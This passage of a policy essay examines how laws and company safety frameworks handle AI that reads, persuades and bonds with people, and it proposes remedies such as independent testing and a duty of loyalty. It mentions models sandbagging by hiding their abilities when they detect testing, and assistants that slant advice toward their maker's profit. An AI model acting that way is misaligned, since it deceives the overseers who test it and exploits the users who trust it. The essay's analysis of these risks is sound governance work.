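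Institutions provide another check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available corrections would fail. Many organisations require two officials to approve a large payment. If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each official, and they decide independently, it has a 9% chance of persuading both. The second approval adds much less protection if both officials ask the same AI assistant for advice.

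Persuasive AI could also leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI's effect depends on whether it does better or worse than existing advocacy. In their earlier study, the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate, so competition for influence may not reward accuracy. But a rule that made all AI less persuasive would also weaken the chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

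## What existing rules and company policies cover

The main laws and company policies on AI treat reading people, persuading them and bonding with them as separate matters. Most apply only to particular uses of AI or recognised kinds of harm, and few depend on how good the AI is with people. Their gaps are easier to see with a hypothetical assistant that is better than any human at all three, never lies, and has users who adore it. The company behind it earns more the longer people talk to it.

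### Rules on reading people

The European Union's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies regardless of how accurate the AI is, but it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. An employer who scanned workers' voices for signs of boredom would break it, but one who scanned the wording of their emails would not. In other settings, companies can use biometric emotion recognition if they meet further duties, including telling people about it. These rules don't cover an assistant that only reads text, however much it can infer about a user's feelings or private life.

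EU data protection law reaches further because it covers any "profiling", which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone. A company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent, and must explain what it is doing. The conditions are stricter for sensitive subjects such as health and political opinions. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan.

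An assistant that infers a man is lonely and softens its tone has profiled him, but it hasn't made that kind of decision about him. Consent is also a weak protection here, because people readily agree to requests from someone they like and trust. The assistant would therefore get permission more easily than a company its users disliked.

### Rules on persuasion

The AI Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers such distortion whether or not the company intended it. A second ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it is doubtful whether ordinary loneliness or grief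 would count.

If a chatbot falsely tells a widow that her bank is about to fail, and she moves her savings into a worthless fund, the case probably meets every condition of the first ban. The imagined assistant probably breaks neither ban if it gives her twelve accurate reasons to choose a decent fund that its maker owns, and she ends up slightly worse off.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating ability. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. The code's four main risks are cyber offence, chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A model safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI, covers the same four. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes influencing large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion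 as well as deception, so an honest assistant wouldn't automatically be exempt. But the code largely leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a lot depends on their own policies.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Before a public release of such a model, Google would have to assess its safeguards and document why the remaining risk was acceptable. Google also recommends protecting the model against theft, but not with measures that would slow innovation much, because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than some other dangers and society to be able to defend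 itself.

Google calls this level exploratory and classes it as a misuse risk, meaning the danger comes from people who use the model to cause harm. The imagined assistant could be persuasive enough to reach the level and still not fit that category easily, since nobody is misusing it. Google's assessment can also consider what rival models already do. If a competitor had released an equally persuasive model with few safeguards, releasing another would add less risk, so each company could have a reason to release a model it would have refused to be the first to release.

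The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the latest version of the framework an improvement overall but criticised it for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. This reliance matters more for manipulation than for hacking, because the terms "substantially" and "high stakes" leave a lot of room for judgement.

#### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

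Under the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI graded its models' persuasiveness on a scale from "low" to "critical", as it did their abilities in cybersecurity, weapons and acting autonomously. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the AI blogger thezvi, the critical level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" by the time OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

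Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company decided that persuasion didn't meet all these conditions, but didn't say which it failed. It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies, which prohibit using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

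Persuasion is measurable, and cheap one-to-one argument with millions of people is arguably new. Severity is probably the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI that defrauded people of $1,000 each would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. A stolen election might cause no damage that anyone could measure in dollars. The condition that harm be immediate or irreversible also fits explosions and epidemics better than a slow loss of judgement.

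OpenAI's decision is defensible. A company can't fix a country's politics by adjusting a model, and a framework that covers every serious problem may draw attention away from the worst ones. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue (Fortune, 2025). But thezvi objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its list of risks needing more research, which included nuclear weapons. That seems the stronger criticism, because doubts about how to measure a danger, or how it would unfold, are a reason to study it.

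The category has partly returned because of the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The framework has three capability tiers for hacking but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand.

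Monitoring can catch a customer who runs a thousand fake voters, but it is less likely to catch an assistant whose ordinary answers favour its maker's interests, because no customer is doing anything wrong and the company would be investigating itself. OpenAI may change its approach again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the older framework after one of its models came close to the critical level for hacking.

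### Rules on companions

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), applies to AI that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what the AI can do, and the bar is low enough that a charming general assistant could meet it even if its maker never advertised it as a friend. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

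California law requires a company to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The company must also have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break and tell them again that they are talking to an AI. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These rules give almost no protection to an adult who knows the assistant is an AI and never mentions self-harm, even if he becomes very attached to it.

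New York's law (S-3008C, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*) is similar. It requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. It also requires reminders that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. Adults must get the reminders too, even if they already know.

California has since gone much further for children. In September 2026, its governor signed a bill named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law replaces the earlier rules for minors, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety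 Requirements*. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of its requirements start that July.

By default, children's companion chatbots will have no lasting memory, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and no push notifications. Children will be able to use them for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies will have to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, simulating romantic interest, or asking them to buy things to keep the relationship going. Independent auditors will check compliance, starting by 2029 for existing services, and prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations.

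The law addresses bonding more directly than any of the persuasion rules address persuasion, but it mostly restricts tactics. One rule listed by National Law Review bars a chatbot from claiming to understand a child because of their special relationship. A chatbot could understand the child better than anyone else does and still comply by never saying so. The limit of two hours a day also allows a lot of time. Adults in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed measurable signs of attachment after less than four hours of conversation in total, which a child could reach in two days. The rule against encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support might restrain the imagined assistant more, but none of these limits protects adults unless a company chooses to apply them to everyone instead of checking ages.

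Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 applied to adults as well. They covered AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft barred companies from designing these services to replace human companionship or make users dependent. Companies also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and step in.

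This approach is the most likely to cover the imagined assistant, because some of the duties apply when a user becomes dependent, even if nobody has lied. But to notice that someone is becoming dependent, a company has to analyse that person's emotions closely, which privacy rules try to limit. In an authoritarian country, the government may also take an interest in the results.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

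Character.AI, a companion service where people create characters and talk to them, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It put its platform and its users' chat histories up for auction. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Many users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The sale also included risk scores the company had given some users.

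Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject Character.AI's sale of users' chats. The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information for money. Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* quoted their complaint that nothing in the proposed agreement restricted what the buyer could do with the data, "including selling it". The only known bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was one day old when Character.AI chose it to open the bidding.

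Smirks and Pangs won the bidding for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* valued the bid at $32 million, including non-cash items, and reported that the buyer wouldn't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs a judge's approval, and the hearing is on 7 December. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reported the company's position that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the records are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts.

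That defence has some force, because deleting every record would also erase the shared history that some users value, and people can grieve when a companion changes. But the attorneys general were right to worry about what a new owner could do with the records. Language models can infer a lot about someone's personality from an interview of about 3,000 words, and a devoted user may have written hundreds of times as much, including things they have never told a friend. Leaving out minors' accounts also doesn't protect a 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old.

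The cash part of the bid comes to about $1.30 per adult American account, including the app. The price is low partly because the business was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Still, a buyer could acquire millions of people's confidences, and the characters those people already trust, for much less than it would cost to win those confidences, and wouldn't need an AI that was superhuman at anything.

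Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reported that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late for the auction. California's law will restrict the sale of children's data from companion chatbots. Adults will still depend mainly on general privacy law and on promises from companies that may not survive.

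### One threshold and several verdicts

A law aimed at social superintelligence would have to specify how good with people an AI has to be. Suppose a regulator required independent oversight of any AI that met this condition:

> In typed conversations about public policy that last about 15 minutes, the AI, working at its normal speed, changes strangers' opinions by at least 3.6 percentage points more than elite debaters do.

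The margin is the gap between elite debaters and random online workers in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest, so the AI has to beat the debaters by as much as the debaters beat the workers. It passes, with a lead of 4.6 points. The table shows whether an AI would still pass if parts of the condition were changed, based on results from earlier experiments.

| What changes | Result | Does it pass? |
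|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 points ahead | Yes |
| Debaters first get coaching | 4.1 points ahead | Yes |
| Margin rises to 5 points | 4.6 points ahead | No |
| Margin rises to 5 points, and the humans are random online workers | 8.2 points ahead | Yes |
| AI writes at human speed and length, against coached debaters | Roughly level | No |
| Researchers measure opinions 5 to 10 months later, for all the human persuaders together | 1.5 points ahead | No |
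| Ability becomes forecasting beliefs, against the average of three students | 13 points ahead | Yes |
| Ability becomes forecasting beliefs, against the best of those students | 2 points behind | No |

Each ability would need its own margin. The last two rows measure correct answers instead of changes of opinion, so 3.6 points doesn't mean the same thing there. A 3.6-point margin wouldn't work for bonding at all, because researchers often measure closeness on a short scale of overlapping circles.

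Using a ratio doesn't solve this problem, because the result still depends on when the effect is measured. If the AI had to be twice as persuasive as the debaters, it would fail at first, since its effect was about 12.9 points and theirs was 8.3. Several months later it would pass, because its remaining effect was 1.9 points and the human persuaders' was 0.4, a ratio of nearly five. But that ratio is almost meaningless, since the human effect was by then too small to distinguish from zero. As the effects fade, an AI can therefore drop below a threshold set in points while rising above one set as a ratio.

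The verdict also depends on who has to prove what. If $d$ is the measured lead and $SE$ is its standard error, the true lead probably lies in the range:

$$d \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard error of the 4.6-point lead were 0.8, giving a range of 3.0 to 6.2 points. A regulator who had to prove that the lead was at least 3.6 would fail, because it might be only 3.0. A company that had to show its AI was below the threshold would also fail, even with the margin set at 5, because the lead might be as high as 6.2. OpenAI has sometimes been similarly cautious about other dangers, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

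The right threshold depends on what happens when an AI crosses it. If the result is only more testing, the threshold can be low because a mistake does little damage, and the AI should be tested at the speed its users will experience. A ban would also need evidence of harm, since being more persuasive than a debater isn't harmful in itself. OpenAI's old critical level, convincing almost anyone to act against their interests, would be too high for either purpose, because people would need to prepare before an AI could do that.

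No version of this threshold would cover an AI companion that rarely argues about policy, so a regulator worried about users becoming dependent would need a separate test lasting months.

### Four remedies

**Disclosure** is the easiest remedy and the most common in law. Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes them feel less close to it, but hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. It does even less for people who already know. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, disclosing who benefits, through warnings and labels on sponsored books, made no clear difference to how often people chose them. Disclosure is still worth having because people have a right to know what they are dealing with and because journalists and researchers can use the information, but it shouldn't be the main protection against an AI that people trust.

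**Limits on speed or length** have better evidence behind them, at least for political argument, where they removed the AI's lead over expert debaters. But they would also make AI worse at much of what people want from it. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis, for example, may need a thousand words of explanation at once. A regulator could apply the limits only to political advocacy, but would then have to decide whether an answer about the causes of inflation counts.

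Limits on each message also don't limit the whole relationship. If a companion wrote at the slowed-down AI's pace of about 55 words every 92 seconds, and the user took as long to reply, it could still send about 39 messages in two hours, or over 2,100 words. Short, slow messages may even suit friendship, since friends tend to write that way. Caps on daily use, like California's for children, are better suited to limiting bonding, but many adults would reasonably resent them.

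**Independent testing** could show what an AI can do before millions of people talk to it. Google DeepMind (2026) has published a method that measures both how well an AI manipulates people and how often it tries to. Researchers randomly assign people to have no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions, and then compare changes in their attitudes and behaviour. How often an AI tries is important because a model that could manipulate people but never does is less worrying than one that does so unprompted.

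Outsiders could run such tests for little money by industry standards. The contest with expert persuaders involved 18,978 conversations. At about 14 minutes each and £12 an hour, paying the people being persuaded would cost roughly £53,000. The expert persuaders and the rest of the survey would add to that.

The main weakness of testing is that it can't cover every risk. Researchers can't ethically try to ruin volunteers, and a test of a few weeks can't reproduce a companionship of several years. A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" when the model hides its abilities. Even if the imagined assistant passed every test of honesty, the results wouldn't show how its maker would use the assistant's influence.

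**A duty of loyalty** would require an AI company to put its users' interests ahead of its own. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to their clients, who depend on them and can't easily check their work. People who rely on an AI for advice are in the same position. The duty wouldn't limit how perceptive, persuasive or lovable an assistant could be, but it would bar the company from using those abilities against the user. For example, the assistant couldn't recommend the company's own fund to a widow when another was better for her, or keep a lonely man talking at midnight to earn advertising revenue. Anyone who bought a bankrupt companion service would take on the duty along with the users' chats.

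California's new law applies parts of this idea to children. According to National Law Review, companies won't be able to sell a child's data, target advertisements using what a child confides, or let a chatbot present spending money as necessary to keep its friendship. Extending those rules to adults would be a good place to start, since few adults want to be exploited in these ways.

A broader duty would be harder to enforce. Lawyers have a defined task, but people talk to an assistant about almost anything, and they disagree about what is good for them. A loyal assistant might tell a man to drink less, or might respect his wish not to discuss it. A court would also struggle to determine whether one slightly slanted answer in a private conversation came from disloyalty or an honest mistake.

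Testers could detect disloyalty more easily across many conversations, by comparing a chatbot's recommendations when its maker stands to gain with those it gives when its maker doesn't. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of people choosing sponsored books was 34 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted those books than when it described them neutrally. That gap directly measures how far the chatbot served someone other than the user. A regulator could limit it without deciding which books people ought to read.

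But loyalty to the user doesn't protect anyone else. An assistant could be loyal to a fraudster while writing to his victims, or to a political party while calling voters. The victims and voters would still have to rely on fraud and election law, and on whatever limits apply to the assistant's persuasion.
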